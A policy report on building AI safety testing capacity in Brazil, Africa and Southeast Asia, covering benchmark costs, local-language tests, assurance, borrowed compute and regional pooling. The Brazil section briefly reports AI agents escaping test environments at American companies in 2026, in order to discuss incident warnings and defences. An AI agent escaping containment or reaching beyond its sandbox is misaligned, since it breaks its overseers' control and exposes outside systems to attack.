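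Those who doubt that a poorer country needs its own institute usually begin with the cost of testing the most advanced models. Dias gives figures for HELM, a broad 2022 benchmark from Stanford University. Its makers tested 30 models in 42 scenarios, sent 17.4 million queries, and paid $38,001 to use the closed models. The open models took about 19,500 GPU-hours, which would cost $58,500 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, more than four times India's subsidised rate. The whole run would cost less than $100,000, or about $3,200 per model.

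Brazil could certainly afford that. But each HELM question needs only a single answer, and the figure excludes the cost of designing the benchmark. Testing agents, or whether models can help with biological weapons, costs more and requires much rarer specialists. So although cost is a good argument against copying the British institute, it is a poor one against running any tests at all.

The sceptics' second premise is that other countries publish their results anyway. Brazilian officials can, for example, read the British institute's findings on Mythos for free. Results such as how well a model finds weaknesses in software should be much the same in Brasília as in London, so paying to measure them again would be wasteful unless Brazil had reason to distrust the British result. Brazil still needs a few specialists to understand the findings and notice what the British left out, but they don't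 need a laboratory.

Another claim is that local harms should be funded first. Diniz and Garcia Redondo cite the organisation SaferNet, which identified 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in Brazilian schools, with at least 72 victims across ten states. The victims and perpetrators were all under 18. A government with $7 million to spend could reasonably put protecting these children ahead of preparing for a hypothetical attack by an advanced model.

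The premise is sound, but it doesn't determine how to divide the money. Some of the remedies, such as counselling and police work, have nothing to do with AI evaluation. But testers could find out which popular image tools will make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph and whether a supplier's fix works, and ANPD could use the results under the children's law it already enforces. Local harms are also difficult to rank when nobody has measured them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) warns that the harms of AI in developing countries are under-documented, and recommends that those countries lead a review of what happens after systems come into use. A small Brazilian team could start with such a review.

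### Languages, uses and borders

Supporters of a local institute reply that foreign tests miss local languages and uses, and there is strong evidence for this. When the international network tested agents, automated scorers made far more mistakes in some languages than in others. Neither of the network's two exercises in 2025 included Portuguese. Models may handle Portuguese better than Kiswahili because it is much better represented online, but this is only a guess until someone tests it.

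Adapting a benchmark for Brazil would take more than translation. Dias describes how Indian researchers adapted a standard test of bias, which covered race, religion and disability but not caste. Before they could run the experiment, they had to remove or rewrite unsuitable questions, have people check that the rest made sense in India, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and then devise new measures. Brazilians would have to do similar work on, say, prejudice against people from the country's north-east, which an American benchmark is unlikely to cover.

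Such gaps matter because Brazil has so many users. Diniz and Garcia Redondo cite a survey finding that 50 million Brazilians used generative AI, and an OpenAI figure of about 215 million messages a day from Brazil to ChatGPT. Suppose, as an invented rate, that one message in a million received a dangerous answer that an English-language test would not have caught. Brazilians would then receive about 215 such answers a day, so the country can't leave even rare failures for others to handle.

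None of this requires a separate institute. A university, Inmetro or a team inside ANPD could write and run tests in Portuguese. Brazil could also use the hub-and-spoke model, with ANPD's accredited institutions as the spokes, or share an institute with its neighbours.

The last premise is that even a country that develops no advanced models has to care about severe harms, because they cross borders. This is right. In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments at American companies, and an agent that reaches the open internet can try to break into a server in São Paulo as easily as one in California. Brazil is therefore exposed to mistakes in laboratories it has no authority over.

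It is less clear that a Brazilian institute would have helped. The escapes began during the companies' own internal tests, which an evaluator in Brasília would not have seen. Brazil would have gained more from a prompt warning, an emergency contact at the developer and a few people able to work out which Brazilian systems were at risk. PL 6237 would let ANPD decide how companies report serious incidents, and those reports could provide the warning if foreign developers also had to file them. A testing team could also study the same kind of behaviour in open-weight agents and advise banks and ministries on how to protect themselves. Preventing escapes would still depend mainly on the United States and the companies.

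Together, the premises favor a small permanent testing team over a new institute. Brazil needs people who can read foreign results, test in Portuguese and respond to an incident, and it could draw them from the 200 posts it has just created. The main reason to house them outside ANPD would be to win developers' trust. That reason would be much stronger if companies offered Brazil early access to their models, but there is no sign so far that they have.

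### Assurance, and who pays for it

Dias proposes sharing the work among more organisations. She defines AI assurance as assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. Developers can do this themselves, hire an auditing firm, or open their systems to universities and civil-society groups. Certifiers check products or organisations against a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI. Public bodies would still have a role, but the state would no longer need to employ every tester.

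Her brief draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. She recommends that a country first assess its own AI risks and decide what needs checking. It should then choose suitable methods, pay for skills and infrastructure, set the criteria and cooperate with other countries. For the first step, she cites Somos Civic Lab, which is developing a form of red teaming for Latin America. It teaches policymakers and affected communities about AI, brings them together to deliberate, and invites developers to improve their systems in response.

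Parts of this would fit Brazil well. Under PL 6237, ANPD would issue guidance on how to assess whether systems conform to the rules, encourage recognised certificates, and accredit outside institutions for audits and research. It could order an audit without having to carry it out itself. Sector regulators could also require a qualified professional to take responsibility for a high-risk system before it goes on the market.

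In a commercial market, companies normally pay the auditors who examine their systems. This saves public money, but it gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. The client also chooses what to have checked. A hospital supplier may pay for a certificate that helps it win contracts, but nobody has a similar reason to pay for a study of whether a free chatbot gives bad advice in Portuguese to people who can't afford a doctor.

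Commercial demand for assurance is weak. One of Dias' interviewees told her that the companies in the Global South that pay for it mainly have clients abroad and do so because of foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Most developing countries have no comparable law. Certification bodies often lack the staff and money to take on AI work, while universities and civil-society groups have little access to public funding. Strict professional standards could also exclude local auditors who can't afford internationally recognised qualifications.

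Dias recommends a mix of public and private money. This might work in Brazil if companies paid for compulsory audits of their high-risk products and the government paid for checks on the auditors and for tests that no customer would buy. ANPD could make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit by choosing the auditors, or by collecting a fee from the companies and paying the auditors itself. Either arrangement would need a clear legal basis and a few public employees able to recognise a bad audit.

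Companies might object to the cost, and foreign companies might have their governments' support. Dias notes that the EU's rules provoked threats of tariffs, which most developing countries would struggle to withstand. Brazil's Congress hasn't yet created the legal duty that would bring auditors customers, and even if it passed a law this winter, most auditors would have to wait until the end of 2028 for them.

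## Borrowed computing: company credits, research grants and donated GPU time

A small testing team in Brasília or Nairobi can work without owning much hardware. It can ask AI companies for free use of their models or servers, pay for computing from a research grant, apply for time on a public supercomputer, or rent processors by the hour. It can also download an open-weight model and run it on an office machine. Because an institute has to repeat its tests whenever a model changes, it needs to know how easily it could lose access to each of these options.

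| Source of computing | Who can end it | How long it usually lasts | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider credits | The company | Until the credits or the project run out | Questions to the company's closed models, or runs of open-weight models on its servers |
| Research grant | The funder, usually only when the grant ends | One grant cycle, sometimes several years | Whatever the budget covers, including paid annotators |
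| Donated supercomputer time | The computing centre | A fixed number of hours, often within a year | Large runs of open-weight models, but none of closed ones |
| Paid cloud use | The provider, if the customer breaks its terms or stops paying | As long as the money lasts | The same as credits, within the budget |
| Open-weight model on the team's own machine | Nobody | Until the machine fails or is too small for newer models | Repeated tests of smaller models, including their internals |

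"Provider credits" can mean credits for a model service, which let testers query a company's closed models, or cloud credits, which let them run any model whose parameters they have, including a competitor's.

Supercomputing centres tend to grant a block of hours and review the project before they give more. The Italian consortium Cineca runs one such machine, Leonardo, in Bologna. EuroCC Montenegro's *Uhura Solutions Awarded Extension and Additional HPC Resources on Leonardo Supercomputer* reports that the company, which makes financial software and is unrelated to the Uhura benchmark, received 4,500 more node-hours for 12 months after a positive evaluation. Each node has four GPUs, so the award equals 18,000 GPU-hours. Jobs on such machines usually wait in a queue, which suits a planned benchmark better than an urgent question from a minister.

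### What the credit schemes promise

Adan and colleagues collected the published terms of the schemes that African projects had used, plus a few others. These were the commercial ones as of December 2025:

| Scheme | Duration | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | One project, length not disclosed | New application, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | One project | New application |
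| Google Cloud research credits and Gemma academic programme | One credit cycle | New competitive application |
| Microsoft Azure credits | Length of the credit agreement | New application |
| AWS research credits | 12 months | New competitive application |
| Oracle for Research | One project | By application |

None of these renews automatically. That suits a researcher who wants to publish one paper, but an institute that needs to repeat the same test every year would have to compete again each time. A selection panel may find a proposal to repeat last year's test uninteresting.

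None of the companies discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. Private agreements may contain such rules, so an institute should get the right to publish in writing before it starts. Charitable funders are clearer about this. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, requires open data and public results. The Hewlett Foundation generally leaves academics free to publish and can fund several years at a time.

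Model credits pose a further problem for safety testing, because researchers in the OpenAI and Anthropic schemes must still follow the companies' usage policies. A researcher who asks a chatbot hundreds of times to impersonate a mobile-money agent looks very much like a criminal. Adan and colleagues cite Longpre and others, who warn that researchers probing models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, and who want companies to promise such researchers a safe harbour. Until the companies do, an institute would be wise to pay for its most provocative tests itself or run them on open-weight models.

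### Ten projects and what they ran on

Two of the twelve African projects in the study were Kenya's contributions to the joint exercises. Research groups ran the other ten, eight with borrowed computing and two with none.

| Project | What the team did | Computing | Independence of the African team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI (Uganda) | Measured how much speech data a recognition system needs | High-end GPUs paid for by a Hewlett grant | High |
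| SAfriSenti (South Africa) | Tested sentiment analysis on 115,000 tweets in five languages | University computers and paid cloud services | High |
| InkubaLM (Lelapa AI, South Africa) | Built a small language model and tested it on six tasks | Eight GPUs through free Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Uhura (Masakhane) | Translated science and truthfulness questions into six languages | Free OpenAI credits and online access to closed models | Partial |
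| AfroBench (Masakhane) | Combined 22 datasets into 15 tasks covering 64 languages | Google Cloud and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench (Masakhane) | Translated three tests into 17 languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| Medical audit (Georgia Tech and Google Research) | Looked for cultural bias in medical answers, using herbal remedies from ten African countries | Not described | Not assessed, no authors from African institutions |
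| Fetal ultrasound (Barcelona) | Tested an image model on scans from five African countries | One consumer-grade graphics card | Not assessed, African co-authors only collected images |
| HealthBench critique (Qhala, Kenya) | Criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark for neglecting tropical diseases, among other faults | None | Over the critique only |
| Higher-education review (Rwanda) | Reviewed studies of AI in African universities | None | Over the analysis only |

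Sunbird's study shows that computing can be a small part of a project's cost. To find out how many hours of recorded speech a system needs before it can transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, the team prepared 270 hours of training audio, trained models, tested them on 6,910 samples and studied their errors under real conditions. This took about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost $60 at $3 per hour. Even if failed attempts had multiplied that by ten, the computing would have cost only $600. Sunbird's independence still depends on the renewal of its grant, presumably because it has to pay the people who prepare the recordings and study the errors.

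IrokoBench needed far more people because translators worked by hand on three kinds of question in 17 languages: whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics problems, and multiple-choice exam questions. The team combined a Lacuna Fund grant, Oracle computing credits, support from OpenAI's researcher programme and Google's Gemma programme, and a grant from Cohere For AI, each with its own application and end date.

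If each of the five had an 80% chance of renewal, independently of the others, the team would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all five back (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It wouldn't need them all, since the translations already exist and one company's servers can replace another's. But only OpenAI can give free access to its closed models. If it said no, the team would have to find the money or leave those models out, in which case readers could no longer follow their scores from year to year. AfroBench's team eased this problem by publishing AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark that costs less to run.

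The Barcelona study needed only its one graphics card. The researchers trained a model on Spanish ultrasound images, checked it on Danish ones and then adapted it to hospitals in Uganda and four other African countries using images from a few patients at each. The African data came from 120 patients in total. After adaptation, the model reached an AUC above 0.98, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

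A hospital in Kampala that buys a new scanner may have to adapt the model again. It could probably afford the graphics card, but it would also need someone who can adapt the model and tell whether the adaptation has worked. As far as the study's documents show, nobody in Uganda was trained to do this. Including two or three African engineers on the Spanish team might have helped.

Sunbird was limited by money, though it needed very little of it for hardware. IrokoBench was limited by access that kept expiring, and the African hospitals lacked expertise and a say in the design. SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label tweets, so the team kept full control but couldn't easily grow.

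Adan and colleagues treat credits inconsistently, so their ratings need some care. Their rule is that credits give partial control, and they apply it to Lelapa, which has venture capital to fall back on. But they class the infrastructure of all three Masakhane benchmarks as external, although those teams also used credits. This affects which category a project falls into, but all four are rated as having "partial" independence, so the broader finding holds.

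A more serious weakness is that a project that failed for lack of a GPU would probably have left no paper to study. The sample therefore can't show how often a lack of hardware prevents good tests, only that good tests are possible on little hardware. Broader evidence comes from the Science for Africa Foundation (2026), which surveyed African research institutions in March and April 2026 and kept 67 of 118 responses after a quality check. On a scale from 0 to 3, the institutions averaged 1.20 for their readiness to do science that relies heavily on data and AI. Hardware was one of many problems, along with electricity, connectivity, procurement, funding and skills. An institute that accepts a free server may therefore be unable to get a spare part through customs or hire anyone to maintain it.

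### Where the 5% figure comes from

The claim that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) website dated 12 November 2024. People usually credit the claim to the UNDP itself. Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa, and Celina Lee founded Zindi, a network of African data scientists.

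Tsado and Lee had previously looked at data on the computing used by 11,000 Zindi members. About 1% had GPUs at their workplace, and another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud, usually with credits or venture capital. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free online service with limits on use. Tsado and Lee don't date the analysis or explain how they measured access.

The number describes Zindi's members, who may include many students and hobbyists. It measures what kind of access they had, but not whether it was enough for their work. It overstates access in one respect, since Tsado and Lee themselves describe most of the 4% as short of computing. But it probably understates how many people can do testing. The SAfriSenti team used a paid version of Colab for part of its work, and somebody with a laptop can send test questions to a chatbot's online service.

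The post's prices are also odd. It says that most of the 4% can afford about $1,000 a month, enough for two hours a day on an older A100 GPU, or about $17 an hour. It later says that $5,000 a month buys five hours a day, or $33 an hour, which is closer to the price of a server with eight such GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1,000 would buy 333 hours, or about 11 hours a day, and Sunbird could have run its study 16 times on one month's budget.

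The same doubt affects the post's case for buying hardware. Tsado and Lee estimate that $1 million in cloud credits would support ten startups for two years. The same sum spent on GPUs in Africa would support 50% more startups, with twice the daily use, for at least five years, which is 7.5 times as many hours (1.5 × 2 × 2.5). If an hour means an hour on one GPU, the purchased machines would supply about 274,000 hours, fewer than the 333,000 that $1 million would rent at $3 each. If it means an hour on an eight-GPU server, buying would provide far more computing than renting. Either way, the calculation assumes that people use the machines for many hours every day, which a small testing institute might not do.

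Tsado and Lee have an interest in the answer, since they propose a $15 million investment in GPU clusters, but they also know the practical problems with credits well. African users may have to wait for newer GPUs until customers elsewhere have finished with them, and good teams use up their allotment within months. Earlier American programmes gave credits to people who didn't use them. Using credits also doesn't teach people how to install and run a cluster.

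Access may have improved since. Ranjan (2025) reports in *Cassava Technologies and Zindi Join Forces to Power Africa’s AI Ecosystem* that Zindi signed a memorandum with Cassava, an African technology company, to offer Zindi's members GPUs as a service. But in December 2025 Adan and colleagues still found no documented Cassava programme for AI researchers.

### 1.5 million GPU-hours in Nairobi

The largest recent offer of borrowed computing in Africa came on 10 February 2026, at a forum in Nairobi that Kenya and Italy organised with the UNDP. The organisers announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 innovators across the continent. An equal split would give each about 11,500 hours. The whole award equals about 171 GPUs running continuously for a year. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would be worth $4.5 million, about twice what India has set aside for AI safety over five years.

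It isn't quite clear who supplies the 1.5 million hours. The headline of UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) names Cineca and the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a G7-endorsed body that Italy and the UNDP lead. In the same release, Italy's ambassador mentions the hours "with Cineca" and then credits from AWS and Microsoft, as if the credits were additional. But the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026) attributes the hours to Cineca, AWS and Microsoft together. The embassy's June follow-up, *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026), says the 130 had used GPUs on Leonardo and cloud services from AWS and Microsoft, but it doesn't divide the total either.

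Whether computing comes from a company or a public centre would matter to an institute that tests AI systems. Microsoft and Amazon sell AI services that the institute might want to examine, while a public computing centre in Bologna has no such product to protect.

A public safety body almost certainly couldn't have applied. The award seems to belong to the Hub's Compute Accelerator Programme. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) lists a planned intake of 20 ventures with proven products and 100 at an early stage. That makes 120 rather than 130, but the dates fit, and the embassy calls the 130 the Hub's first cohort. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development says the programme is for ventures that have working AI products and need to grow. Egypt Innovate's *AI Startups* (2025) also invited research institutions, in 14 countries including Kenya, so a university that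 tests models for the government might have had a chance. Notices give the deadline as either August or September 2025, about five months before the announcement in Nairobi.

The programme was due to end in March 2026. If the hours expired with it, the startups had little time to use them after the announcement, although some had presumably been using theirs since the autumn. The organisers haven't published how many hours any startup used. In the one public result, Crane AI Labs processed Luganda, a Ugandan language, on Leonardo. The embassy calls Crane the first African language technology company to run a model on a European supercomputer.

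The award is large for testing AI but modest for building it. African companies and researchers have 7 million GPU-hours of unmet demand for training over three years, according to the World Economic Forum, and the award's 1.5 million hours would cover about a fifth of that. For an evaluator, one of the 130 shares would be enough for nearly 580 studies like Sunbird's, or more than half of the computing that Stanford's HELM benchmark used for all its open models.

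The organisers would therefore have given up very little by reserving one share for public testing. Kenya's government was a co-host, and its envoy, Philip Thigo, spoke at the forum. He could reasonably ask for a share in the next round.

Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* advertises a more local option in Nairobi, with free computing, local storage and ready-made datasets. The cloud company Angani is one of the partners. Local storage could help with medical records or other data that a government doesn't want to send abroad. The hub would still decide who uses the machines and for how long.

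### Do open models even out the ability to test?

Open-weight models appear to let institutes run tests without asking developers for permission. Once an institute has downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw or change that copy. The institute can repeat a test exactly, examine the model's internals, and retrain it to see whether its safeguards hold. Teams in Nairobi and London have the same rights in these respects.

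An essay for the American think tank Brookings examines this argument as it applies to Africa and is more sceptical, partly because it uses "open-access AI" to mean any kind of sharing, including online services that a company can switch off. Its complaints about dependence on developers apply mostly to those services and to unreleased models, and are much weaker for a model the institute has already downloaded.

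Hardware remains a limit for the larger models. The memory needed just to hold a model, in gigabytes, is roughly

parameters (in billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Users can compress them to about 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | 0.4 billion | 0.8 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
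| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | About 203 GB |

InkubaLM runs on a laptop. A compressed Gemma 2, one of the models in the network's multilingual exercise, fits on a good gaming card with 24 GB. Llama 3.1 405B, which the network used in its pilot, needs at least eleven GPUs with 80 GB each at 16 bits, or three after compression. Both setups also need some extra memory to run the model. Compression can change a model's answers, so a team that tests the compressed version can't be sure the full model behaves the same way.

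The big model is still affordable, since eleven GPUs for twelve hours would cost about $400 at $3 per GPU-hour. The main difficulty is having someone who can run it across eleven GPUs and notice when it isn't working properly. Electricity is another problem for a team that wants its own server, since Brookings reports an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with one in North America.

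A bigger limit is that open models aren't always the ones people use. A test of Gemma can't show the answers ChatGPT's many users in Brazil get, though it can suggest what to test ChatGPT on. If several open models give bad medical advice in Portuguese, it's worth paying to run a few thousand such questions through ChatGPT.

Future releases also depend on decisions by AI companies and the American government. Brookings points out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral have both become less open. It also raised concerns about a January 2025 American rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models and exempted 18 allies, none of them African. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, but a later government could impose something similar.

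Brookings proposes that African researchers specialise in tests that developers do badly, such as tests in African languages, and trade the results for access to closed models. A company that wants customers in Kenya has a reason to find out how its model fails in Kiswahili. But the nearest precedent isn't encouraging. Kenya's institute brought this kind of knowledge to the joint exercises, and there is no record of it running a model as a result.

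## Sharing an institute within a region: Southeast Asia and Africa

Free credits and donated GPU time last only as long as the provider renews them. Several countries could instead jointly fund one institute, test platform or team, an arrangement called regional pooling.

In an invented example, five neighbouring countries each have $1 million a year for testing AI. A test platform and core team cost $3 million a year, however many countries use them. Each country also needs $400,000 a year for local work, such as writing tasks about its own problems and paying people to review the answers. A country working alone would need $3.4 million, more than three times its budget. If the five share the platform and team, they need $3 million + 5 × $0.4 million = $5 million, which equals their combined budget.

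Now suppose one of the five countries doesn't pay, leaving the institute with $4 million. If it stops working for that country, it needs $4.6 million and is $600,000 short. If it continues, perhaps because the government promises to pay next year, it is $1 million short. Even if the fifth country gets nothing, the other four get only $250,000 each for local work instead of $400,000, unless they pay more. If a second country stops paying, the remaining $3 million covers the platform and the team but no local work.

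The remaining members could make up the difference, but each departure increases what each of the others has to pay. With *n* members, each pays ($3 million ÷ *n*) + $0.4 million.

| Members | Total cost | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| 2 | $3.8 million | $1.9 million |
| 3 | $4.2 million | $1.4 million |
| 4 | $4.6 million | $1.15 million |
| 5 | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |
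| 6 | $5.4 million | $0.9 million |
| 15 | $9.0 million | $0.6 million |
| 55 | $25.0 million | $0.45 million |

A finance minister who agreed to pay $1 million would owe $1.15 million after one country left and $1.4 million after two, and might well decide to leave too. A sixth member would remove much of this risk, because six countries would contribute $6 million and need only $5.4 million. Any one of them could then leave without raising the others' payments. The original five could also save $1 million before the institute opens, which would be enough to keep serving a country that misses one year's payment.

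In general, if the fixed costs are *F*, each member pays *c* and each needs *v* for local work, the group needs at least *F* ÷ (*c* − *v*) members. In this example, that is $3 million ÷ $0.6 million, or five. The example leaves out the costs of cooperation, such as travel, translation and separate reports for each government. If these came to $100,000 per member, the group would need $3 million ÷ $0.5 million, or six members instead of five.

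Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Going from one member to five saves each country $2.4 million a year. Going from five to 55, the number of states in the African Union, saves only about another $545,000. A region therefore doesn't need all its governments to agree before it starts.

The European Union already pools much of this work in its AI Office, but its members share an AI law and a large common budget. Southeast Asia and Africa have no comparable law or budget.

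### Southeast Asia's safety network

Southeast Asia has taken the first formal steps. The 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) include Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, and developing economies such as Laos and Timor-Leste. At a meeting in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, their leaders adopted the founding declaration of an ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). Because it is a declaration and not a treaty, national parliaments didn't have to ratify it.

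CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* summarises the declaration. The network is voluntary and non-binding, and it respects national sovereignty. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards, in support of ASEAN's existing groups of officials on digital policy and AI. Companies, universities and civil-society groups can take part. The leaders left their digital ministers to decide how the network would operate and be funded.

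Malaysia proposed the network and made it a priority of its year as ASEAN's chair. According to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from a Malaysian government agency, the digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. The leaders' declaration came nine months after the ministers' endorsement.

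*As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks*, a February 2025 article from the think tank ISIS Malaysia, had suggested a slower route. ASEAN would first agree on definitions, guidelines and ways to assess risk, then train people and run pilot projects, and only at the end consolidate a permanent network of governments and outside groups. The think tank warned that so many participants could have conflicting interests and deliberate for a long time. ASEAN more or less reversed this order by founding the network before it had run any known pilot.

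The digital ministers took up the plan again in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. The month before, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) had reported that Malaysia would bring the meeting a formal proposal for a secretariat and a governing council of senior ASEAN officials. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) later quoted Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, as saying that his colleagues had endorsed the leaders' declaration. The secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur.

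It is less clear that the ministers settled how to fund the safety network. Their joint statement, ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), mentions neither a secretariat nor a budget for it. The declaration puts ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance in charge of cooperation on AI and lists the network among the "supporting mechanisms". The tasks it names, none of which requires testing a model, are sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring uses of AI, and setting up sandboxes, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

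The network's budget and staff numbers do not seem to be public, nor do any evaluations it has carried out. ASEAN's Secretary-General called the step crucial for turning principles of AI safety and ethics into institutions (*SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). That may prove right, but so far ASEAN has only a forum for officials. In the invented example, a small secretariat and some meetings would cost far less than $3 million a year, but each member would still have to find a test platform elsewhere.

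ASEAN's usual way of funding common institutions could keep the network small. Under the ASEAN Charter, all members contribute equally to the main Secretariat in Jakarta. If the network copied this rule, Laos would pay as much as Singapore, and the budget would in effect be limited to what the poorest members could afford. The Hanoi declaration encourages financing from foreign partners and international organisations, which would ease the problem for as long as they kept contributing.

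Richer members could pay more, but then the institute would depend heavily on them. Suppose one of the five countries in the example pays $2 million and the other four pay $750,000 each, for the same total of $5 million. If one of the smaller payers leaves, the institute is $350,000 short. If the largest leaves, only $3 million remains, enough for the platform and the team but not for any local work. The largest payer could therefore get its way by threatening to leave, even without a formal veto.

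### A platform in Singapore and a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur

Southeast Asia already has a working test platform in Singapore. Singapore's safety institute led or co-led all three of the international network's joint tests and ran the models for much of the testing. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* describes how the institute develops tests for data leaks, cyber threats, fraud and harmful content, and checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English. In October 2026 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, cited the institute as a model for other countries.

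Singapore belongs to the ASEAN network as a member state but has no publicly announced special role in it. It will chair ASEAN in 2027. Its plans for that year included shared AI tools, more use of AI by businesses and easier movement of data across borders, Baharudin (2026) reported in June 2026 in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. Easier data transfers could also help safety testers, for example if reviewers in Hanoi had to read transcripts stored on a server in Singapore.

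ASEAN could save most of the fixed cost by letting all members use Singapore's platform. Each country would then pay for its own tasks, reviewers and extra computing. Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia would gain a lot, because the international network's multilingual exercise in 2025 covered Malay but not Thai, Vietnamese or Khmer.

The other members would depend on Singapore as much as Kenya did in the joint tests unless a written agreement gave them accounts on the platform, a set number of runs and the right to publish. Singapore would have to accept that some of these runs served its neighbours' priorities. A few engineers from the other members could also work in Singapore for a year or two and learn to run the platform.

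Malaysia is building its own testing body. Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* reports that the government has announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute, which is to assess and red-team AI systems, train specialists and support standards. The article also describes AI Malaysia Berhad, the new body in charge of the country's AI policy, as the national AI security institute, so it is unclear whether Malaysia will have one institute or two.

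If the national institute and the ASEAN secretariat are in the same city, they could share engineers, and Malaysia might let its neighbours use any platform it builds. The risk is that regional work would come second to national work. Malaysia's government hopes the institute will make the country a regional hub for AI safety, but Singapore could reasonably claim to be one already. If the two countries built competing platforms, they would waste much of what pooling is supposed to save.

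### The proposal for an African institute

Africa has a more ambitious plan but no institution yet. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI safety institute for the whole continent. According to the paper, no African country has a dedicated safety institute, which is hard to reconcile with Kenya's seat in the international network and the Kenyan team that took part in the network's tests. The paper's 25 authors include Adan and Wiaterek, who later studied who controls African AI evaluations.

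The paper cites a survey, the Global Index on Responsible AI, to show how little governments were doing. The survey found evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, by government or anyone else, in only 11 of 41 African countries. Only Kenya had evidence in all three of the index's categories: government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups. The data end in November 2023, so they don't cover later efforts such as South Africa's draft AI policy framework of 2024. Even so, most African countries would probably be starting from almost nothing.

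Segun and his co-authors propose that the institute test AI models developed in Africa, study the risks of large-scale AI on the continent, and build tools to detect and reduce those risks. It would form local teams to deal with particular problems, such as false information that manipulates public opinion. It would also work with universities and civil-society groups, advise governments and regulators, and speak for African priorities abroad.

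Testing African models would be the cheapest of these duties, since some of them run on a laptop. But many Africans use chatbots from American companies, and the paper also proposes that the institute evaluate the most advanced models. It therefore recommends that the institute "work to secure access to advanced compute", but does not specify whether to buy, rent or borrow it. The choice matters because less than 1% of the world's supercomputers are in Africa, according to a figure the paper cites.

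The proposal includes no cost estimate, host country, number of staff or plan for what would happen to national institutes. The continental body would connect with local governments and regulators and strengthen their capacity, but Kenya, for example, would need to know whether to keep its own team, merge it into the continental body or use it as that body's local office.

In the same paper, Segun and colleagues separately recommend test suites for more than 25 African languages as part of a system to warn of deepfakes and organised disinformation. If each test costs $50,000 per language, as assumed in an earlier example, one test in 25 languages would cost the institute $1.25 million. The institute could begin with three or four widely spoken languages, but it would have to explain to other members why their languages had to wait.

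The African Union has moved more cautiously. In its 2024 Continental AI Strategy, it asks governments to develop rules for the safety of advanced AI and calls for technical standards, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on peace and security. By August 2025 it had appointed the expert group, which can warn governments about autonomous weapons or election deepfakes but has no test platform. It is unclear whether the Union has taken up the idea of an institute since then.

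Segun and colleagues want to turn the conference into a permanent forum of all 55 members, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish an annual report, draft model laws and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users. Joint negotiation could be one of the main benefits of pooling, because a company would find it harder to ignore a request for access to its models from a whole continent than from a country with a few hundred thousand users. The forum would still need technical staff to advise it on what to request.

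### Encode's call for a feasibility study

Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, young activists from Encode, an advocacy group with chapters in several countries, asked richer governments to help. Their January 2025 paper, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, lists establishing AI safety institutes in the Global South as its first objective. It doesn't specify whether several countries would share an institute or each would have its own. The paper calls for a feasibility study to begin within six months, a detailed plan with funding proposals within a year, and the first groundwork by the end of the second year.

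On that timetable, the groundwork would begin in early 2027. No such study seems to have taken place. The closest equivalent is probably the single-region study that Malaysia, itself a developing country, led for the ASEAN network.

Podar and colleagues also propose three kinds of help from existing institutes. The first is an emergency protocol for sending experts and resources to vulnerable countries in an AI-related crisis. The second is adapting the institutes' safety protocols to local languages, laws and infrastructure, in partnership with the countries concerned. The third is joint research, technology transfer and fellowships for people from the Global South.

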